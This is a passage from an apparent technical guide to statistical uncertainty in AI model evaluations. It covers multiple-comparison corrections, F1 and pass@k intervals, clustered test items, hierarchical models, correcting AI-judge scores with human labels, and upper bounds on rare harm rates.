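The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons. Comparing every pair of models takes ten tests for five models and 190 for 20. If the five models were equally good and the ten tests were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would give a family-wise error rate of about 40%. The tests are not independent, because they share models and items, but the rate is still well above 5%.

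The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons a 5% level becomes 0.5% for each. The *Šidák correction* is slightly less strict, at $1-0.95^{1/10}=0.51\%$. Either correction raises the confidence interval multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.80, making the intervals 43% wider. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power, when the two models disagree on 15% of items, then requires about 780 shared items instead of 460.

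*Shaffer's procedure* gains power by using the logical relations between hypotheses. Suppose that three comparisons of models A, B and C give p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04. The smallest is below $0.05/3$, so at least two of the models differ. If A and B differ, C can't equal both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality can be true. Shaffer's procedure therefore tests each of those two hypotheses at 5%, and all three differences are significant. Only the first would be significant under Bonferroni.

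The *Romano-Wolf procedure* instead resamples the items for all models together, which preserves the correlations between their scores. It bases its thresholds on the largest differences that arise by chance in the resamples. Arawjo recommends it for tests with at least 30 items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. He also recommends Shaffer's if any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, since Romano-Wolf can then give too many false positives. This exception applies to many safety tests, because a model that passes almost every item may have fewer than five failures even in a large test. For simultaneous intervals on all the differences, he recommends the Šidák correction.

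Picking the model with the highest score causes a further problem, because that score is likely to be inflated by luck. If ten models all have a true pass rate of 80% and their results on 100 items are independent, the best of them will score about 86% on average. The excess is smaller if the models tend to fail the same items. The same bias arises when a developer tries ten prompts on one test and reports the best result. Testing the winner again on fresh items and using the new score removes the bias.

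### Intervals for F1

Some benchmarks give each answer an F-score, for example based on the words it shares with a reference answer, and average these scores. The ordinary standard error works for such an average, but the formula for pass rates generally overstates the variance of fractional scores. Miller found that Meta had mistakenly used the pass-rate formula for such scores in its report on the Llama 3 models.

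An F1 computed from the total counts of a classifier's hits and errors is a ratio, so the central limit theorem does not apply to it directly. The *delta method* approximates the ratio with a straight line near the observed value. Bowyer and colleagues derive the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2\,TP+FP+FN}}.$$

The earlier invented test had 8 correct flags ($TP$), one false alarm ($FP$), one miss ($FN$) and 90 correct non-flags. Its F1 is 0.89 with a standard error of 0.078, so the interval runs from 0.74 to 1.04. Like the Wald interval for a pass rate, it extends past the maximum possible score.

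The Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior over the shares of the four outcomes, which has the weight of one imaginary item of each kind. The evaluator updates this prior with the observed counts, draws many sets of shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, and calculates F1 for each. In this example, the middle 95% of the values runs from 0.60 to 0.95. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, such intervals had close to nominal coverage, while bootstrap intervals had too little. As with pass rates, the simulations drew the true shares from the same prior the method uses, which makes all four outcomes equally common on average. That assumption does not fit classifiers that look for something rare.

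The interval is wide because the 90 correct non-flags are not used in calculating F1, which leaves only ten of the 100 items. Adding only items that the classifier should flag would change F1 itself, because F1 depends on how common such items are. Recall avoids this problem because it is the pass rate among only those items, so the Wilson interval applies to it. For the 8 out of 9 in this example, the interval runs from 57% to 98%.

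## Related test items, repeated runs and hierarchical models

The formulas for pass-rate intervals assume that items are independent, but many test sets contain groups of related items, such as one harmful request in 20 wordings or five questions about the same passage. A model that fails one wording will often fail another, so an extra wording adds less information than a new request would.

### Effective sample size

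Suppose a test has $n$ items in groups, or *clusters*, of $m$ items each. Every item score has variance $\sigma^2$, scores in the same cluster have correlation $r$, and scores in different clusters are unrelated. The total score of one cluster has variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\,r\,\sigma^2,$$

because it contains $m$ items and $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of items. Adding this up over $n/m$ clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average score:

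$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

Independent items would give the same variance with only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

items. This number is the *effective sample size*.

For example, a developer might write 25 prompt templates and produce 20 variants of each. If $r=0.3$, the 500 prompts carry as much information as about 75 independent ones ($500/6.7$). At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.8.

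Writing more variants of the 25 templates barely helps, because even unlimited variants would raise the effective sample size only to $25/0.3$, or about 83. Fifty templates with ten variants each would give about 135 from the same total of 500 prompts.

Anglin estimates $r$ as the share of the variance that lies between clusters, then uses the effective sample size in the Wilson formula. A further correction for the small number of clusters multiplies $n_{\text{eff}}$ by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For 25 templates, $t$ is 2.06, which reduces $n_{\text{eff}}$ from 75 to 67. If the model passes 400 of the 500 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 69% to 88%, compared with 76% to 83% for independent prompts.

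The choice of unit matters in safety tests too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios, each in two versions. For a model with no observed failures, it gives an upper limit of 8.8% on the failure rate, counting each scenario as one observation. Treating all 80 runs as independent would have lowered the limit to 4.5%.

### When more runs stop helping

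Repeated runs on one item also form a cluster, because they share the item's difficulty. Let $V_B$ be the variance of the pass probability from item to item, and $V_W$ the average variance of a single run around its own item's probability. With $n$ items and $K$ runs per item, the average score has variance

$$\frac{V_B}{n}+\frac{V_W}{nK}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for two invented tests of 20 items. In one, as in Miller's worked example, the pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% ($V_B=1/12$, $V_W=1/6$). In the other, half the items have a pass probability of 5% and half have 95% ($V_B=0.2025$, $V_W=0.0475$).

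| Runs per item | Evenly spread | 5% or 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Unlimited | 6.5 | 10.1 |

In the evenly spread test, ten runs per item achieve most of the possible reduction in standard error. In the other test, even unlimited runs would reduce it by only a tenth, because most items give the same result every time.

Tests of agents often resemble the right-hand column. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, analyses four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. With about ten runs per task, each model passed every run or failed every run on most tasks. The data contain 11,650 runs, but the effective sample size for a claim about tasks of this kind in general is much closer to 165.

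An evaluator with a fixed budget can calculate how many runs to buy. If creating a new item costs as much as $c$ runs, the variance is lowest at about

$$K=\sqrt{c\,V_W/V_B}$$

runs per item. For $c=50$, this is 10 runs in the evenly spread test and 3 in the other. If new items cost nothing to create, one run per item is best.

This calculation is for generalized accuracy, the pass rate on all items of the same kind. For benchmark accuracy, the pass rate on exactly these items, the term $V_B/n$ disappears and more runs keep reducing the standard error. In the test with probabilities of 5% or 95%, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is 4.9 points with one run per item and 1.5 with ten. Keller and colleagues show that the ordinary standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences between items as error.

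Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from repeated runs and how much from differences between questions. Keller and colleagues found that a set of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. One task asks questions about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of the average score more on the logic task, while extra questions would improve it more on the table task.

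### Pass@k

When software can check an answer, as with computer code, a user can sample several attempts and keep one that works. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For an item with pass probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

The plug-in estimate replaces $p$ with the observed rate, $c$ successes in $n$ runs. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a different estimate in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

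$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the share of groups of $k$ runs, chosen from the $n$, that contain no success. The estimate is therefore an average over groups of distinct runs, which makes it a U-statistic, like the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD. It is unbiased whenever $k$ is at most $n$.

With one success in 10 runs and $k=5$, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five runs do not include the success. The unbiased estimate is therefore 0.50, while the plug-in estimate is $1-0.9^5=0.41$.

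A single result is not enough to tell which estimator is better, since 0.41 would be exactly right if $p$ were 10%. In that case, the number of successes in 10 runs would vary from test to test, and over repeated tests the unbiased estimate would average 0.41 and the plug-in estimate only 0.35. The plug-in estimate is too low on average because pass@k is a concave function of $p$.

Evaluators have to compute pass@k for each item before averaging. If a model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, its pass@5 is 50%. Putting its overall pass rate of 50% into the formula would give 97%.

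The unbiased estimate still has a large variance. In the example with $p=10\%$, its standard error for a single item is 0.33. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that this noise makes model rankings unstable, especially when $k$ is close to the number of runs. They ran eleven models 80 times on each question of four mathematics contests and used resampling to find how many runs a stable ranking requires.

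| Contest | Average accuracy | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44 runs | 70 runs |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27 runs | 49 runs |

On the other two contests, AIME 2024 and 2025, the pass@k rankings often did not converge. Hariri and colleagues recommend a Bayesian score instead. But with a uniform prior, this score ranks models in exactly the same order as average accuracy, so its faster convergence comes from using every run rather than from the Bayesian method.

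The comparison also favours average accuracy, because it treats the average-accuracy ranking after 80 runs as the correct one. Pass@k measures something different. Suppose one model solves the same 40% of items on every run, while another solves every item on 20% of attempts. The first has the higher average accuracy, but the second has the higher pass@8, at 83% against 40%. More runs would not make the two rankings agree. Average accuracy is the better choice for ranking models that get one attempt, but pass@k is still relevant when a user, or an attacker, can retry until something works.

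For error bars on pass@k, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model and are unsure how best to build an interval from the central limit theorem. With several hundred independent items, the ordinary standard error is reasonable, because the score is an average of unbiased item estimates. The intervals that Hariri and colleagues propose cover only the noise between runs on fixed questions, so they apply to accuracy on the benchmark but not to new questions.

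### Standard errors with few clusters

Miller's adjustment for related items is the *clustered standard error*, which needs no separate estimate of $r$. Its formula adds the products of deviations for all pairs of items in the same cluster:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clust}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\;\sum_{i\neq j}(y_i-\bar y)(y_j-\bar y)}.$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, $y_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $\bar y$ is the overall average. Suppose a test has four passages with five questions each, and a model answers 5, 5, 4 and 1 of them correctly. The pass rate is 75%. The ordinary standard error is 9.7 percentage points, and the clustered standard error is 16.4.

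With so few clusters, the clustered standard error is unreliable. If the model had answered four questions correctly on every passage, the formula would give a standard error of zero. In less extreme cases, the estimate still tends to be too small, because it measures deviations from the sample's average. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. With four clusters, Student's t distribution gives 3.18, which widens the interval from ±32 to ±52 points.

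Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated data. They drew an overall pass rate $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 100%, and a number $d$ that determines how similar the clusters are. They then drew each cluster's pass rate from a Beta$(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta))$ distribution. Two items in the same cluster have correlation $1/(1+d)$, so the correlation is 0.5 when $d$ is 1, its average value in the simulation.

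In the smaller tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error produced intervals with correct coverage. Only a Bayesian method had correct coverage at every size. It draws many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors, weights each pair by the probability of the observed cluster totals given that pair, and takes the interval from the weighted values of $\theta$. As in the paper's other simulations, the priors matched the simulated data, which favours this method.

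Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but Anglin's later simulations suggest that the Wilson interval with both corrections is suitable. The simulated classifier had an average accuracy of 90% on texts from 5 to 50 people, and results for the same person had a correlation of about 0.1. With about three texts per person, coverage stayed near 95% throughout.

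The related Agresti-Coull interval adds two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures. With about 30 texts from each of 20 people, it had 93.0% coverage when Anglin corrected only for the effective sample size, and 94.7% when Anglin also corrected for the number of clusters. A bootstrap that resampled only people had 91.7% coverage, while a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which also resamples the texts within each chosen person, had 94.7%. Both bootstraps included an imaginary person with one pass and one failure.

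*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate computer applications, which resamples scenarios, then the settings within each scenario, then runs. Resampling runs alone would leave out the differences between scenarios. A bootstrap cannot make up for having very few clusters, however. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses one to three training seeds and warns that the coverage of its intervals is only approximate. It relies more on its method having done better in all nine combinations of seed and test environment.

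### Partial pooling

Small subdomains cause a similar problem. Suppose a safety test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests about fraud, hacking and chemistry, but has only ten chemistry items. Analysing the chemistry items alone gives a very wide interval. Combining all the items gives a narrow one but assumes that the model refuses equally often in all three subdomains.

A *hierarchical model* offers a compromise by treating the three true refusal rates as draws from a shared distribution and estimating the distribution and the rates together. Each subdomain's estimate moves towards the shared average, and moves further if the subdomain has few items. Statisticians call the approach *partial pooling* and the movement *shrinkage*.

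If the shared distribution is a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and the weight of $w$ items, the estimate for a subdomain with $s$ refusals in $n$ items is

$$\frac{s+w\mu}{n+w}.$$

A large $w$ means that the subdomains are very similar. The table uses $\mu=85\%$.

| Subdomain | Refusals | No pooling | $w=20$ | $w=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 45 of 50 | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Hacking | 44 of 50 | 88% | 87% | 86% |
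| Chemistry | 6 of 10 | 60% | 77% | 84% |

The fraud and hacking estimates hardly change, but the chemistry estimate depends mostly on $w$. The Wilson interval for chemistry alone runs from 31% to 83%. The 95% credible interval is about 60% to 90% with $w=20$, and 79% to 88% with $w=200$.

If chemistry is similar to the other subdomains, pooling corrects for an unlucky result on ten items. But perhaps the developer trained the model to refuse requests about fraud and hacking and overlooked chemistry. The true rate might then be 60%, and the narrow interval from the analysis with $w=200$ would hide this. Evaluators should therefore also report the unpooled counts, and collect more items where the two estimates disagree. For example, 60 refusals in 100 chemistry items would lower the estimate with $w=20$ to 64%.

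A full hierarchical model estimates $w$ from the data, but three subdomains provide little information about how much subdomains vary. The same difficulty appears in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), which models how often debates collapse after starting with a correct majority. Its data cover 3,145 debates but only four language models. The credible interval for the standard deviation between models runs from 0 to 2.07 on the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\log(p/(1-p))$. A standard deviation of 0 would mean that all the models are equally prone to collapse, while 2.07 would mean that a model one standard deviation above average has a collapse rate of 10% if the average model's rate is 1.4%.

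With so few groups, the prior for the spread largely determines the amount of pooling. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between subdomains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a pass rate of 50%. Their subdomains have hundreds or thousands of items, which can override the prior. But with a standard deviation of 0.2 and only ten items, a subdomain's own results would receive less than a tenth of the weight in its estimate. The choice of prior therefore matters for the small evaluations, with fewer than 20 data points, for which they present HiBayES as suitable. They advise simulating data from the priors before the analysis to check that the assumptions are reasonable.

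Evaluators can also check whether pooling improves predictions of left-out observations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, compared pooled and separate analyses this way and chose a pooled one. Such a check supports pooling overall, but it can easily miss one unusual task with few observations.

### Hierarchical models on real benchmarks

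Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Their model estimates pass rates of 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The ordinary 95% intervals are almost the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so pooling makes little difference with this much data. Luettgau and colleagues say the ordinary standard errors are much narrower than their credible intervals and could mislead readers, but the fair comparison is between the two sets of 95% intervals.

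The overall score changes more. Averaging all the items gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items, while the hierarchical model's overall estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domains. The figures differ because the hierarchical model's estimand gives both domains equal weight. A simple average of the two pass rates would give the same figure as the model, but two domains are too few for a reliable interval around it.

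Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as performing equally well if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable in small samples. A model that passes 5 of 10 items has a 95% interval from about 24% to 76%, which contains the interval for a model that passes 550 of 1,000, yet their true pass rates could easily differ by 20 points.

The benefit of a hierarchical model is clearer on GAIA, where the AI models always passed or always failed more tasks than a simple binomial model can account for. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success probability, much as Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster its own pass rate. This version fitted the data better. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary also reports that more reasoning effort improved some AI models' results.

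*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES models with a bootstrap that resamples clusters. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. This stability is useful, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because strong shrinkage keeps estimates stable even when they are wrong.

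Keller and colleagues fitted *generalized linear mixed models*, a closely related type of hierarchical model, to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. For generalized accuracy, they gave scores similar to the plain averages but with narrower intervals. These narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, so Keller and colleagues advise evaluators to disclose those assumptions and state which kind of accuracy they are estimating.

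The difficulty estimates can also reveal problems with a test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, chemistry was the hardest subject for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' estimated difficulty for the models. A smaller test chosen to match the full test on those labels could therefore be much easier or harder for the models.

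## Correcting AI judges with a small human-labelled sample

The intervals and hierarchical models described so far assume the recorded scores are correct. If an AI judge assigns the scores, some are wrong, and its systematic errors do not average out over more outputs. A thousand judge scores therefore cannot replace a thousand human labels, but a small set of human labels can correct the judge's scores.

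### Judge errors as bias

Suppose a judge flags outputs it considers harmful. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the expected flagged rate is

$$p=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

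In a hypothetical example, a model has a harm rate of 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The judge will flag 2.3% of outputs on average. With 30,000 outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 2.1% to 2.5%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate of 1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For this judge, the bias changes direction at a true harm rate of 7%, so models below that rate look more harmful than they are and models above it look less harmful. In the paper's simulation of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate.

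### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the equation for $\theta$ removes the bias:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate.

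Suppose the judge from the example flags 6 of 300 outputs, or 2%. The corrected harm rate is $(0.02+0.985-1)/(0.80+0.985-1)=0.64\%$. At that rate, about 4.5 of the 6 flags would be false alarms.

The error rates are estimates too. If the 1.5% false-positive rate comes from 3 errors on 200 outputs that humans labelled harmless, its Wilson interval is 0.5% to 4.3%. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would raise the corrected harm rate to 1.9%. At 2%, false alarms would account for all six flags, and the corrected rate would be zero.

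A proper interval has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the sensitivity and specificity, $n$ is the number of judged outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs with human labels. In the example, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and judging unlimited further outputs would lower it only to 1.1. Lee and colleagues use this variance with small-sample adjustments like those in the Wilson interval. If the sensitivity of 80% comes from 16 of 20 harmful outputs, their 95% interval for the harm rate is 0% to 4.3%.

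The formula gives a negative harm rate whenever the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers' points are similar, and replaces negative values with zero. This replacement biases the estimate upward, as it does for kernel distances.

Correction is harder when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of agent conversations in which the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover those defects from a flagged rate of zero. Without human labels, an evaluator could not tell whether the judge had missed defects or there were none to find.

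### When human labels alone are better

In the harm example, human labels alone on 200 randomly chosen outputs would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the corrected judge. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors, although a random sample of labels also gives a direct estimate of the harm rate.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge has the lower variance for the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and judge scores are unlimited, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%, and their formula implies at least 99% when the true rate is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, met the condition. One judge met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well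 as the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels for both purposes:

1. The judge scores all the outputs.
2. Humans label a random subset of them.
3. The evaluator computes the average human score minus the average judge score on that subset.
4. The evaluator adds this difference to the judge's average over the remaining outputs.

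In a hypothetical test, an AI judge scores 1,100 answers and humans label a random sample of 100 of them. The judge passes 84 of the labelled answers and the humans pass 76, so the correction is −8 percentage points. The judge passes 82% of the other 1,000 answers, so the corrected estimate of the human pass rate is 74%.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the expected correction is exactly the judge's average error. Its variance is

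$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{judge})}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{human}-\text{judge})}{m},$$

with $n$ unlabelled and $m$ labelled outputs. More judge scores reduce only the first term. Suppose that, on the labelled answers, the judge passes ten that the humans fail and fails two that they pass. The standard error is then 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the 100 human labels alone. About 140 human labels would have given the same precision, so the thousand judge scores were worth about 40 extra labels.

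A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a tuning weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta=\text{human average}+\lambda\,(\text{judge average, unlabelled}-\text{judge average, labelled}).$$

With $\lambda=0$, the evaluator ignores the judge, and with $\lambda=1$ the formula is ordinary PPI. The variance is lowest at

$$\lambda=\frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{human},\text{judge})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{judge})}.$$

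This is 0.69 in the example. The estimate becomes 74.6% with a standard error of 3.4 points, as precise as about 160 human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge, and that no estimator improves on optimally tuned PPI++ for pass/fail data. They tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The ordinary formula applied to the same 41 to 49 human labels would give widths of only about 23 to 26 points, so the judges were too inaccurate to help in this test, even with the best correction.

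### Choosing which outputs to label

PPI requires the evaluator to choose at random which outputs humans label. Suppose humans instead label only the six flagged outputs in the harm example and confirm two of them. The average difference between human and judge scores is then −67 percentage points, and adding this to the flagged rate of 2% gives an impossible harm rate of −65%.

An evaluator can still label flagged outputs more often than others if the sampling probabilities are known. Chen, Lu and colleagues give a formula that divides each difference between the human and AI judge's labels by the output's probability of being selected. For example, the evaluator might label all six flagged outputs and a random third of the 294 others. If humans confirm two of the six and find one harmful output among the other 98, that output counts three times, and the estimated harm rate is $(2+3)/300=1.7\%$.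 Most applications assume independent random sampling or another scheme fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer extensions let earlier results guide which outputs are labelled next.

Arawjo warns against using the labelled outputs to improve the judge's prompt. The judge would then make fewer errors on those outputs than on the rest and the correction would be too small, so prompt development needs a separate set of labels.

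PPI also requires the labelled outputs to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the two sets have different true rates. With their simulated judge, if the true rate were 50% among the unlabelled outputs and 75% among the labelled ones, PPI would estimate 60% on average. Rogan-Gladen would still centre on 50% with enough labels, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. This is its main advantage over PPI when an evaluator has to reuse old labels.

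### How many human labels a judge is worth

The gain from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between human and judge scores. With $N$ outputs in total, $m$ of them labelled, the effective number of human labels is

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N)}.$$

Arawjo tested this formula in simulations with 1,000 outputs. A judge with $\rho^2=0.4$ multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.5, and one with $\rho^2=0.6$ by about 2.3. He considers a judge with $\rho^2$ below 0.2 too poor to use. With 30 human labels and 300 judge scores, a judge with $\rho^2=0.4$ adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels.

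A high $\rho^2$ is hard to reach when harms are rare. The judge in the harm example classifies about 98% of outputs correctly, but at a harm rate of 0.64% its $\rho^2$ is only 0.20, because most of its flags are false alarms. Even unlimited judge scores would then multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1.25. If half of all outputs were harmful, the same judge would have a $\rho^2$ of 0.64 and could multiply the effective number of labels by up to 2.8.

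### Very few labels

In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone, because it can set $\lambda$ close to zero. But with very few labels, the estimate of $\lambda$ is noisy. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, studied this problem using over 50,000 prompts and answers that humans had labelled for whether the model refused. They repeatedly estimated the refusal rate from a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers. Compared with human labels alone, PPI++ had up to 20% more error for one model's answers and about 30% less for another's.

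Eyre and Madras attribute the failure of PPI++ to low variance in the automatic labels. This variance is the denominator of $\lambda$, so when it is small, a slight error in the covariance changes $\lambda$ a lot. The same problem is likely with rare harms, since the scores of a judge that flags almost nothing hardly vary. Eyre and Madras add a positive constant to the denominator, as in ridge regression, which pulls $\lambda$ towards zero. In the case where PPI++ failed, this version had about 10% less error than human labels alone.

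Arawjo also shrinks the estimated weight in small samples. His software doesn't report corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels, and he recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. These limits are rules of thumb. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a labelled sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no harmful outputs, in which case it can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

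### High agreement and false positives

Researchers often check a judge against some human ratings, report high agreement, and then run ordinary significance tests on the raw judge scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and systems of equal quality. For rating-scale data, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement on several common measures was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail data, the false-positive rate fell with higher Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement adjusted for chance, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

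The likely reason is that high agreement leaves little random noise to mask a small systematic error. A larger sample has a similar effect. Suppose a judge gives one system's answers an extra 0.1 points because they are longer, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. A test at the 5% level would then show a false difference 11% of the time with 100 answers per system, and 61% of the time with 1,000.

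Arawjo's PPI-corrected versions of nine common tests kept the false-positive rate close to 5% in these simulations when the labelled outputs were a random sample. He also tried the correction on 860 real student essays about four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics ($p=0.47$). The average score of six AI judges agreed well with the humans (weighted kappa 0.66), but a test on the raw judge scores found a significant difference ($p=0.00019$). With 30 human-labelled essays per topic, the corrected test gave $p=0.31$. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, it reported a significant difference 5% of the time. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that such an error can happen with real judges but not how often it does.

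### Comparing two models with one judge

An evaluator comparing two models may want to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to both. This is safe only if the rates are the same for both models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the difference estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

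| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction increased the raw error. Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so no single pair of error rates fitted both models, and dividing by a small J magnified the mismatch. The PPI++ estimate had the correct sign but overstated the difference, and its interval excluded the true value. Results were similar with a second judge on the same questions.

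Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, along with the number of human labels and whether the models share them. If J is low or differs between the models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than pick the correction with the most favourable result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an example with 48 human-labelled outputs in each of two conditions. After a Rogan-Gladen correction, the 95% interval for the difference between the conditions ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, so the paper does not present the difference as a headline result.

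## What zero or few observed failures show about rare harms

Safety tests often find no harmful outputs. The observed harm rate is then 0%, but the true rate can still be high enough to cause many harms when the system is widely used. Even if every output is scored correctly, the number of trials limits how low a harm rate the test can establish.

### The rule of three

If every trial has the same harm rate $p$ and the trials are independent, a test of $n$ trials comes back clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives

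$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this *rule of three* in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report lists no complications. They gave it for samples of more than 30.

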